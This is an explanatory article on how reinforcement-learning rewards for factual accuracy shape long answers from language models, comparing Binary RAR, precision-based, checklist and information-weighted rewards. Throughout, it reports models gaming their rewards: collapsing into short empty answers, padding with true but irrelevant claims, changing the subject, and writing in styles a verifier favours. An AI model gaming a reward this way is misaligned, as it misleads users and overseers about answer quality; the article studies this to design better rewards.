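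Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers decided when to stop training. They ended a run if the model's score on any of ten general tests, including AlpacaEval, dropped by more than 10%, so a Binary RAR model that had collapsed into empty answers would not have become the final model. The rule worked less well for the VeriScore model, whose training ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, when its AlpacaEval score was already down 23%.

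### Changing one part of the reward at a time

To find out why Binary RAR worked, Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards. The first turned VeriScore into a pass/fail label by giving 1 to answers in which at least half the claims were supported. General quality still suffered, and the researchers blamed the score's sensitivity to writing style. Making a reward pass/fail is therefore not enough to protect quality. The standard for passing also matters, and here an answer could pass with up to half its claims unsupported.

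Another reward used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model learned to add correct statements of little relevance, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Such padding can raise any reward based on a share. If one of an answer's five claims is wrong, adding five true but pointless claims raises the score from 80% to 90%. Under Binary RAR, the wrong claim makes the answer fail with or without the padding.

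In the last alternative, the most relevant to degrees of truth, the same verifier rated each answer from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence for a two-valued reward. But the verifier was told to rate its confidence that the answer contained an error, not how close the answer was to the truth. Scores of 0–2 were for several clear contradictions, 3–4 for one and 8–10 for none. A wrong birth date would belong at 3 or 4 whether it was off by a year or a century. The experiment is therefore evidence against one kind of graded reward, but it did not test a reward that gives credit for near misses.

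The researchers also varied the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing short, uninformative answers that contained few errors but did badly on AlpacaEval. Its answers stayed informative when $\beta$ was 0.003.

The 2025 paper does not name the model that collapsed with a penalty setting of 0.001. It was probably Qwen3-4B, because the main run on Qwen3-8B succeeded with that same setting, while the main run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003. If so, a penalty that was strong enough for Qwen3-8B was too weak for Qwen3-4B.

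A summary for general readers that accompanies the conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but the experiment with the weak penalty is a counterexample.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The conference version also reports a theorem that binary RAR lowers the probability of answers that contain errors and leaves the distribution of error-free answers unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result for any reward of 0 or 1 with a KL penalty.

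The proof is short, and it uses the same formula for the ideal trained model as the birth-date example:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every error-free answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies its probability by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. If the original model was three times as likely to give one error-free answer as another, the trained model will be too. Answers with errors have a reward of 0, so their probabilities are only divided by $Z$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the errors disappear and the trained model approaches the "filtered model", which behaves as if someone had sampled answers from the original model and thrown away every one that failed.

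Filtering can still make a model's answers vaguer, because detailed answers fail more often and so more of them are removed. This can happen even though a vague error-free answer has no advantage over a detailed error-free one. Suppose 80% of the original model's answers to a question are detailed, and a quarter of those are error-free. The other 20% are vague, and 90% of those are error-free.

| Kind of answer | Original model | Filtered model |
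|---|---|---|
| Detailed, error-free | 20% | 53% |
| Detailed, with an error | 60% | 0% |
| Vague, error-free | 18% | 47% |
| Vague, with an error | 2% | 0% |

Among error-free answers, the ratio of detailed to vague is 20 to 18 both before and after training, as the theorem requires. But the share of all answers that are vague rises from 20% to 47%, so the theorem is compatible with a large increase in average vagueness.

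The increase in the share of vague answers isn't necessarily bad. The chance of getting a detailed answer with no errors has also risen, from 20% to 53%. And if the model knew the subject well, so that 85% of its detailed answers were error-free, the vague share would rise only to 21%. Filtering makes a model vaguer mainly on questions where its details are usually wrong, which is roughly what an honest speaker would do. Likewise, if a model never gets a question right but occasionally says "I don't know", filtering leaves only those answers.

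$Z$ is an average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the original model's answers, so it can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. Under the theorem, therefore, training can't make any error-free answer less likely or reduce the share of right answers to a question. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, the share of right answers fell a little, from 20.4% to 18.0% on PopQA and from 48.8% to 44.2% on GPQA. This is not a strict test, because the theorem applies only to prompts the model has trained on, and the model had not trained on these questions.

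The penalty experiment shows a much larger gap between theory and practice. At $\beta=0.003$, ideal training would multiply the odds of an error-free answer by $e^{333}$, a number with 145 digits. At 0.001 the factor is larger still. Either setting should produce the filtered model, with essentially no errors and the same mix of detailed and vague answers. In practice one setting led to short, empty answers and the other did not, and many errors survived in the main runs. (GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so $\beta$ doesn't have exactly the same meaning in practice as in the theorem.)

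Dymetman's explanation is that the theorem assumes training can reach any probability distribution, but a real model may be unable to represent the filtered one. Memorizing one safe answer is easy, while it can be very hard to reproduce the full variety of the original model's answers, excluding those with errors. If the penalty is weak, training will select whichever reachable model passes most often, even if that model has lost nearly all of the variety.

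Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was valid if its first and last symbols matched, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model generated the last symbol from the middle one alone, so it could not reliably match the first. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. The six valid sequences with a different middle symbol made up about 49% of the filtered model's output but almost never appeared in the trained model's.

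Short, safe answers may play the same role for a language model that 000 plays for this toy model. Suppose, with invented figures, that training can reach only two models. One writes short answers that pass 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 60 from the original model. The other writes detailed answers that pass 80% of the time and has a divergence of only 5. Each model's total is its pass rate minus $\beta$ times its divergence. At $\beta=0.001$ the short-answer model scores higher, 0.89 against 0.795. At $\beta=0.003$ the detailed-answer model scores higher, 0.785 against 0.77. Nobody has shown that this happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and Dymetman likewise presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee.

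### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies gave long answers a reward of 0 or 1, so the theorem applies equally to both and can't explain the difference. Neither group tried the other's reward, so the explanations below are inferences from differences between the two set-ups.

Wang and colleagues failed an answer if it contained an unsupported sentence, whereas Chen and colleagues failed it only if the documents contradicted it. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a detail, and the documents settle whether it is true half the time. Under the contradiction rule, the detail causes a failure only if it is false and the documents cover it, so the chance of failure is 5%. Under the support rule, it causes a failure unless it is true and the documents cover it, so the chance of failure is 55%. An answer with ten such independent details passes about 60% of the time under the contradiction rule and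 almost never under the support rule, so the support rule puts far more pressure on a model to leave things out.

The real difference was probably smaller. Wang and colleagues supplied a document with half of the prompts, so the model could see which claims the document supported. For the other half, the judge could draw on general knowledge. Chen and colleagues' experiments also show that the contradiction rule doesn't protect quality by itself, since rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims lowered AlpacaEval scores.

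A weakness of the contradiction rule is that a model can invent details too obscure for the documents to mention. Qwen3-8B does not seem to have done this much. When the researchers tested its biographies, they counted a claim as correct only if evidence supported it, and the number of claims that failed this stricter standard still fell by three quarters.

The strength of training may matter as much as the reward rule. Chen and colleagues showed that a threefold change in the KL coefficient could decide whether answers collapsed. Wang and colleagues did not report their coefficient, but their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was three times as high as Chen and colleagues'. They also stated no rule for ending a run when general abilities declined. Their models could easily have moved further from where they started, which would fit the sudden shortening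 of answers in their early runs.

The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted the required points that an answer made, and Chen and colleagues counted its correct claims. If a minor fact replaces a central one, an answer makes fewer required points but has the same number of correct claims. Despite their disagreement, the studies found similar shortening on the one task they shared, biographies from memory. Wang and colleagues' Qwen model went from 15.4 claims to about 8, a fall of 48%, and Chen and colleagues' larger one went from 30.0 to 13.6, a fall of 55%.

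But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' models almost certainly made fewer correct claims on some tasks after training. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen made an average of 9.5 claims per answer before training and 4.6 after. If the number of supported claims had held steady, at least 4.9 of the original 9.5 would have been unsupported. Only 56% of the original answers contained any error, so those answers would have averaged nearly nine unsupported claims each, almost as many as the total number of claims in an average answer.

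This points to another explanation, the number of errors each model had to remove. In Chen and colleagues' biographies, about 70% of the original claims lacked support, so a model could cut more than half of its text and lose little of value. On FACTS Grounding, 44% of Qwen's original answers had no errors. If errors were spread evenly and independently over the claims, about 92% of the claims had support. Halving such an answer means deleting mostly good material. A pass/fail label would still reward these cuts, because removing even a claim that is 92% likely to be right makes the answer slightly more likely to pass.

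## Does rewarding partly correct answers work better?

One alternative to a pass/fail label is to reward an answer for its factual precision, $S/T$, where $T$ is the number of atomic claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. Each claim is still either right or wrong, but a biography with nine true claims and one false one earns 0.9 instead of 0.

Scoring by precision removes one reason to say less. In the earlier example of a biography with ten independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9, deleting one claim raises the chance of passing an all-or-nothing check from 35% to 39% but leaves the expected precision at 0.9. Deleting a claim raises expected precision only if the model's credence in that claim is below its average across all the claims. Each such deletion raises the average, though, so another claim may then fall below it. A model that kept deleting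 such claims would end up stating only the one in which it had the highest credence.

As the Binary RAR experiments showed, a reward based on a share of claims also encourages padding with safe ones.

### A perfect score for "Biden is a human"

A model that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has a factual precision of 100%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this example in *CORE* to criticize FActScore, a popular program for measuring the precision of biographies. They then trained models to exploit this weakness. Mistral 7B, a small open model, normally scored 54.0%, but it scored 83.0% when trained to write trivial claims and 78.0% when trained to repeat easy ones. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with trivial claims.

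In another test, a language model falsified about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies, and trivial or repetitive sentences were then added. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

They add a filter after the answer is split into claims and before the claims are checked. The user lists claims that are true of almost any subject, such as "is a person" and "exists". The filter weights each claim in the answer by $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability given the listed claims. This is the measure of information from the planets example, and it is zero for a claim that follows from the list. The filter then keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, so "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" count only once.

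With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its trivial ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1%. But the weights only determine which claims to check. "Born in the twentieth century" doesn't follow from being a person, so it can pass the filter and score as much as an exact date. Jiang and colleagues also tested the filter only as a measure, and a model trained to score well on it might find other ways to exploit it.

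### A reward with three terms

A claim can be true and informative but irrelevant to the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this in early training runs at Meta, which they describe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

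They therefore combined precision with two other terms:

$$r=\frac{S}{1+T}+\lambda\ln(1+S)+\mu J$$

The second term rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third term, $J$ is 1 if a language model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much these terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

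The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also affects the incentives. One true claim out of one earns 0.5, ten out of ten earn 0.91 and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. If the model adds a claim in which its credence is $c$, the expected first term rises when

$$\frac{S+c}{T+2}>\frac{S}{T+1},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c>\frac{S}{T+1}$$

The model should therefore add any claim whose credence exceeds the answer's current score. Short answers have low scores, so this version of precision encourages the model to lengthen them.

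An answer with no claims and an answer with only false claims both earn 0 from the first two terms. A model that has never heard of Leon Wildes therefore loses nothing by guessing instead of saying "I don't know", and it can score even higher by changing the subject.

Here are the scores of three invented answers to the question about Wildes, assuming the judge prefers only the second one to the original model's answer.

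| Answer | $S/(1+T)$ | $\ln(1+S)$ | $J$ | Total, $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$ | Total, $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$ | Total, $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims about Wildes, all true | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 30 claims about Wildes, 24 true | 0.77 | 3.22 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| 40 claims about immigration law, 38 true | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.29 |

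The relevance bonus raises the detailed biography's score above the short one's, but the lecture on immigration law scores highest at all three settings. With $\lambda=0$, $\mu$ would have to exceed about 0.15 to change that. A bonus of 0.1 can still affect training, because the algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and the bonus determines which scores highest among those with similar precision.

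Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
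| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, although the researchers had feared it would make the answers less detailed. But relevance suffered. The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, yet the judge rated its answers lowest. The researchers found that it had inflated both figures with general statements that were true but less relevant.

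The model presented as the main result uses $\lambda=0$, so its reward has no detail term. Automatic checkers assessed all the answers, with no human review, although training and testing used different checkers.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one, which they call FactGRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the results using the same questions, judge and claim checker. Overall, no method significantly outperformed the model without this training.

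To see how much irrelevant claims had inflated the scores, they had a language model label each claim's relevance, then recalculated precision without the irrelevant ones.

| Test | Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Biographies | FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
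| General factual requests | Untrained | 29.4 | 19.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| General factual requests | FactGRPO | 25.4 | 17.6 | 62.4% | 47.1% |

For the methods that produced long answers, the filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 from the first term of the reward. An answer to a question about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. These answers came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but that term is worth at most 0.1, and a second run that included it gave much the same results.

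Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their examples show that the reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but the evidence that training on it led the model to make them is weaker. The other methods with long answers had such claims in up to 46% of biographies, so 36% is at the low end. The filter lowered precision on biographies by about 7 points for the untrained model and 4 for FactGRPO, though on general requests it lowered FactGRPO's precision more, by 15 points against 13. All these drops are upper bounds because the filter often removed relevant claims. Where two human annotators agreed on a claim's relevance, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

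The study also does not show that the published gains were illusory. Its FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained only a small add-on to the model, whereas Meta trained the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the model had barely begun to learn the behavior being rewarded. The study also ran each method only once.

One of the five methods, FactAlign, did better when the researchers tested the model its developers had released. FactAlign marks an answer as desirable if a score combining precision with the number of supported claims is above the model's average, and it also labels individual sentences. The released model made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from (12.0 versus 14.7) and slightly more supported ones (32.4 versus 30.5). This is modest evidence that partial credit can reduce errors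 without removing detail.

Two results on the common tests of long answers were exceptions to the finding of no significant gain. In one, FactGRPO's biographies scored 0.342 after the relevance filter, against 0.325 for the untrained model, on a measure that combines precision with progress towards a target of 20 supported claims. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers raised the target to 23.

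The other exception was FAITH, a method built on short questions. It had the highest filtered precision on biographies, 37.2%, but its biographies averaged three words. A released model from another method, KnowRL, improved its SimpleQA score in a similar way. The share of attempted questions it answered correctly rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and it got two of 500 questions right, down from nine.

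FactGRPO had the opposite result on SimpleQA. The untrained model declined 81% of the questions and got 15% wrong, while FactGRPO declined 41% and got 53% wrong. A reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" could explain this, but the change had already appeared before reinforcement learning, after the model was trained to imitate sample answers. For each question, Meta's researchers had chosen the most precise of ten answers as the sample. A refusal contains no claims to support, so they would rarely have chosen one.

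### Partial credit against pass/fail

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained five small models with the three-term reward and with Binary RAR, the pass/fail reward that penalizes only contradictions. The scores below combine precision and recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, capped at 100%.

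| Model | Untrained | Three-term reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards differ by at most 0.7 points, and neither helped the two smaller Qwen models much. Where the three-term reward did help, it did not reproduce the published result. Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 23 in the original study, and nearly all of the gain came from more supported claims. Luo and colleagues used different training questions and a different checker, and they ran both rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them.

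Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tried both $S/T$ and an all-or-nothing score in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Partial credit from $S/T$ gave a slightly higher share of true claims, but its advantage was limited when they judged whole answers. By contrast, Chen, Asai and colleagues had found that Binary RAR, which they devised, removed more errors than a precision reward and did less harm to general quality.

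Two differences between the studies can reconcile these results. Luo and colleagues' measure counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant, so it would miss the padding that the Binary RAR study reported. Their graded reward also included a relevance term, which the Binary RAR study's did not. On present evidence, partial credit reduces errors about as well as a lenient pass/fail label, but without a relevance check it may make answers less useful.

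Luo and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware generation, uses fractions of true claims differently. They label a step of a model's reasoning reliable if the share of its claims that evidence supports is above a threshold. The model learns to write these labels and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. In the basic version, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60% to 71% while its recall fell from 79% to 73%. Both rose for Llama 3.1 8B.

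The method made the Qwen models' answers 56–63% shorter. Recall fell only a little, which suggests that much of the lost text was unsupported, but the cap on recall hides some losses. For example, if a topic's expected number of supported claims is 20, an answer that drops from 40 supported claims to 20 still gets full recall.

### Paying for completeness

Precision, the share of claims that are true, does not measure what an answer leaves out. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with an all-or-nothing reward that included a small penalty for answers with little detail. In the version they adopted, precision in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 29% to 76%, but the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. They also tried two other ways to encourage detail.

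One measure was the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. It lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the compared methods on all three tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model can raise it by making things up.

The other was a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspected that the judge was still considering accuracy, because the original model's long answers were full of errors and the judge seemed to prefer the shorter, more accurate ones.

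A checklist specifies the points an answer should make, so the model isn't rewarded for just any claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, prepares a factual checklist for each question in advance and penalizes excessive length. Without some limit of this kind, checklists encourage rambling, as the coverage-only reward did in the previous section's experiments. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same problem on medical questions and designed a reward called FORK to prevent it.

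FORK divides an answer into units of about a sentence each. A language model decides which units help to address which points on the checklist. Each point has one credit to share among the units that address it, so two sentences that make the same point get half a credit each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the grader sets for each answer. Precision $P$ is then the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct, recall $R$ is the weighted share of the checklist that the answer covers, and the basic reward is their harmonic mean:

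$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them necessary and correct ($P=0.6$), and covers 80% of the checklist ($R=0.8$). Its reward, the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$, is 0.69. If the model adds ten true but needless sentences, $P$ falls to 0.3 and the reward to 0.44, whereas a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.8. The harmonic mean also stays low when coverage is low, even if precision is high. An answer with $P=0.9$ and $R=0.1$ has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

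Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions from the RubricHub collection. GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on held-out RubricHub questions and on HealthBench, a separate medical test.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (original = 1) | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1 | – | – |
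| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

(The paper's summary gives starting win rates of 10.6% and 22.1%. Those belong to OnlineRubrics, a rival method that updates its checklists during training, and not to the ordinary coverage reward.)

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage without the rambling. Its win rate is only slightly higher than that of a much simpler reward, a judge's overall preference, and with a different judging prompt the simpler reward did slightly better on HealthBench (89.4% against 88.6%). FORK has a clearer advantage in how much of the checklist its answers cover.

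The judge rated FORK's answers as more complete and safer than the original model's, but about equally correct. FORK's precision measure penalizes a false sentence as much as a needless one, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a repeated reminder to see a doctor, unless the checklist mentions the dose.

### Errors of different sizes

The fraction of true claims in an answer shows how many claims are wrong but not how wrong they are, as with Marie Curie's birth year. None of the additions to precision described here changes that. Counting claims also ignores their importance, so a person's profession counts no more than the name of their school.

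A near miss can get partial credit by accident. If an answer says that Curie was born on 7 November 1868, a year late, a checker might split the date into a day and a year and mark the day as correct. An answer of 7 November 1968 would then get just as much credit, because the credit comes from how the checker split the date, not from how close the year is.

This also affects what a model learns to do when it is nearly sure. Suppose it is certain that a bridge opened in 1931, 1932 or 1933 but has no idea which. "1932" then has only a one-in-three chance of being right, so in an otherwise reliable answer the model scores better by leaving the year out, even though "1932" would be off by at most a year. It could also write "between 1931 and 1933", which is true, honest and nearly as useful as the exact date, and earns full credit for one claim.

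## Can a reward pay for informative truths?

If the bridge opened in 1932, "between 1931 and 1933" and "in the twentieth century" are both true, and a score that counts true claims gives them equal credit. A reward could still treat each answer as either true or false, but give more credit to true answers that are more informative. It would need a measure of how informative an answer is and a rule for weighing that against the risk of error. Philosophers had proposed both by 1967.

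### How much does a sentence say?

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) measured how much information a sentence carries by the possibilities it rules out. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four kinds, so there are 64 complete descriptions of the community. "The first person is female" rules out 32 of them, while "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" rules out 60.

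They defined two measures. If $m$ is the probability, before any observation, of the descriptions that fit the sentence, then

$$\mathrm{cont}=1-m,\qquad \mathrm{inf}=\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{cont}}=-\log_2 m$$

With equal weight on all 64 descriptions, the first sentence has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. The second has a cont of 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits. The 4 bits for "9 planets" came from the inf measure.

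Neither measure depends on whether the sentence is true. A contradiction has the most content because it rules out every description, while "17 × 19 = 323" has none because it holds in every description. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that contradictions have the most content, explaining that "semantic information is here not meant as implying truth". A reward for content alone would therefore favor strong claims even if they were false or contradictory.

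The philosopher Isaac Levi combined content with truth in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). On Levi's account, someone who accepts an answer risks error in return for relief from ignorance. Suppose a question has $n$ possible answers of equal content, and someone accepts a claim $A$ that leaves $m$ of them open. Its epistemic utility is

$$U(A)=T-q\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where $T$ is 1 if $A$ is true and 0 if it is false. The fraction $m/n$ is the ignorance that remains, or $1-\mathrm{cont}$. The number $q$, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much the inquirer cares about removing it. If the inquirer's credence in $A$ is $p$, the expected utility is $p-qm/n$.

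For the number of planets, with sixteen possibilities from 0 to 15 and $q=0.8$, "8" scores 0.95, "between 7 and 9" scores 0.85 and "0 or more" scores 0.2. The false answers "9" and "15" both score −0.05. Because $q$ can't exceed 1, no false answer ever scores higher than a true one.

The formula also gives a rule for building an answer, which is to drop every possibility with a probability below $q/n$ and keep the rest. If the list covers a century and the three years for the bridge are equally likely, each of them has a probability of a third, far above $q/100$, and every other year has a probability of zero. The answer under Levi's rule is therefore "between 1931 and 1933".

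It does less well on the birth date, where the model's credence is 0.3 in the day, 0.9 in the year and 0.99 in the century. If the possibilities are the 365,000 or so days of a millennium and $q=1$, the expected utility is 0.300 for the day, 0.899 for the year and 0.890 for the century. The year scores only slightly higher than the century, and for any $q$ below 0.91 the century scores highest. The year adds little by this measure because the century already excludes 90% of the days. Inf, by contrast, gives the century 3.3 bits, the year 10.0 and the day 18.5.

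### How people choose

People make a similar trade-off. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants rank estimates of quantities from best to worst. Participants often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a wide range that contained it. Levi's formula rules out that preference because it never ranks a false answer above a true one. Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that standards for estimates should take into account the people who use the estimates to make decisions.

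Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory choose coarser or finer answers to balance accuracy against informativeness. When people know little, they may have no answer that is both informative and likely to be correct. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could be as coarse as they liked. They could avoid the conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

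A speaker can give an over-precise answer without being overconfident. Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern give the example of guessing who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right than "Trump", but "Trump" is more informative, and a speaker may reasonably guess it while having doubts. The listener can't tell from the guess alone how sure the speaker is.

### A score for dates and places

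*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), by Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva, introduced questions with answers at several levels of detail to language model research. Its dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, lists the correct answers to each question from most to least specific. For example, the question of who wrote *The Golden Gate* can be answered with "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". An answer's informativeness score shrinks by a chosen factor at each less specific level.

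Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replaced the chosen factor with a measured one. No answer scores 0, an error scores −1, and a correct answer scores its normalized information gain,

$$G=\frac{\log(W/w)}{\log(W/w^*)}$$

Here $W$ is the range of possibilities before the answer, $w$ is the range the answer leaves and $w^*$ is the range left by the finest possible answer. The gain is inf rescaled so that the finest answer scores 1. For dates, $W$ is 1,000 years and $w^*$ is one day. For places, $W$ is the 1,092 cities in the data and $w^*$ is a single city. An answer that names a continent scores 0.18, a country 0.51 and a region 0.80.

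| Answer | Credence | Information | Score if true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.3 | 18.5 bits | 1 | −0.40 |
| Year | 0.9 | 10.0 bits | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Century | 0.99 | 3.3 bits | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The year now wins clearly, which it did under none of the four graders in the earlier example.

However, the utility doesn't require the model to be sure of what it says. An answer with credence $c$ has an expected score of $c(1+G)-1$, so giving the day beats giving the year whenever the model is more than 77% sure of the day, assuming it has the year right. Suppose its credence is 0.7 in the day and 0.9 in the year. The expected score is then 0.40 for the day and 0.39 for the year, so the model scores best on average by stating the exact date, with a 30% chance of being wrong and no incentive to add "probably".

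### Training a model to say what it consistently says

Ellinger and Groh used this utility to evaluate models and to choose between training settings, but never as a reward. They trained the models to imitate examples instead.

Their main data covered the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. A model answered each question 20 times, and a program looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers shared. For example, if the answers disagreed about the day Einstein was born but agreed on 1879, the target was the year. If no value was shared by 16 answers, the target was "I don't know". The researchers rewrote the model's answers to match the target and trained the model on them. They also added a few GRANOLA-EQ questions, where the target was the most specific correct answer that the model rated above 20 wrong ones, as long as the same was true at every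 coarser level.

For dates and places, the method chose training targets based on how consistently the model answered, not on the facts. If consistency is a fair sign of belief, this makes the method closer to training for honesty than most factuality methods are. But it also preserves false beliefs. Google's Gemma 4 31B originally said that the chemist Harold Urey was born on January 29, 1898. All 20 of its sampled answers agreed on 1898, and after training it gave only that year. The correct date is April 29, 1893.

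The table shows the average utility on people whom the models had not seen in training. For "best fixed level", Ellinger and Groh took the untrained model's answers and reduced any that were more specific than a set level, such as the year, to that level. They chose the level with the highest test score after seeing the results. DRAG, a method from Yona and colleagues, samples many answers and asks the model to combine them into the most specific one they all support.

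| Model | Question | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
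| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Training improved the three smaller models on both kinds of question, and it beat the best fixed level of detail except on LFM's dates, where the two were nearly equal. Simply dropping detail also helped. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates contained the right year.

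These gains depend heavily on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored errors as 0 instead of −1, all four models scored lower on places after training than before, and Qwen also scored lower on dates. The three smaller models' gains on places and Qwen's gain on dates therefore came from making fewer errors, while their points for correct information fell.

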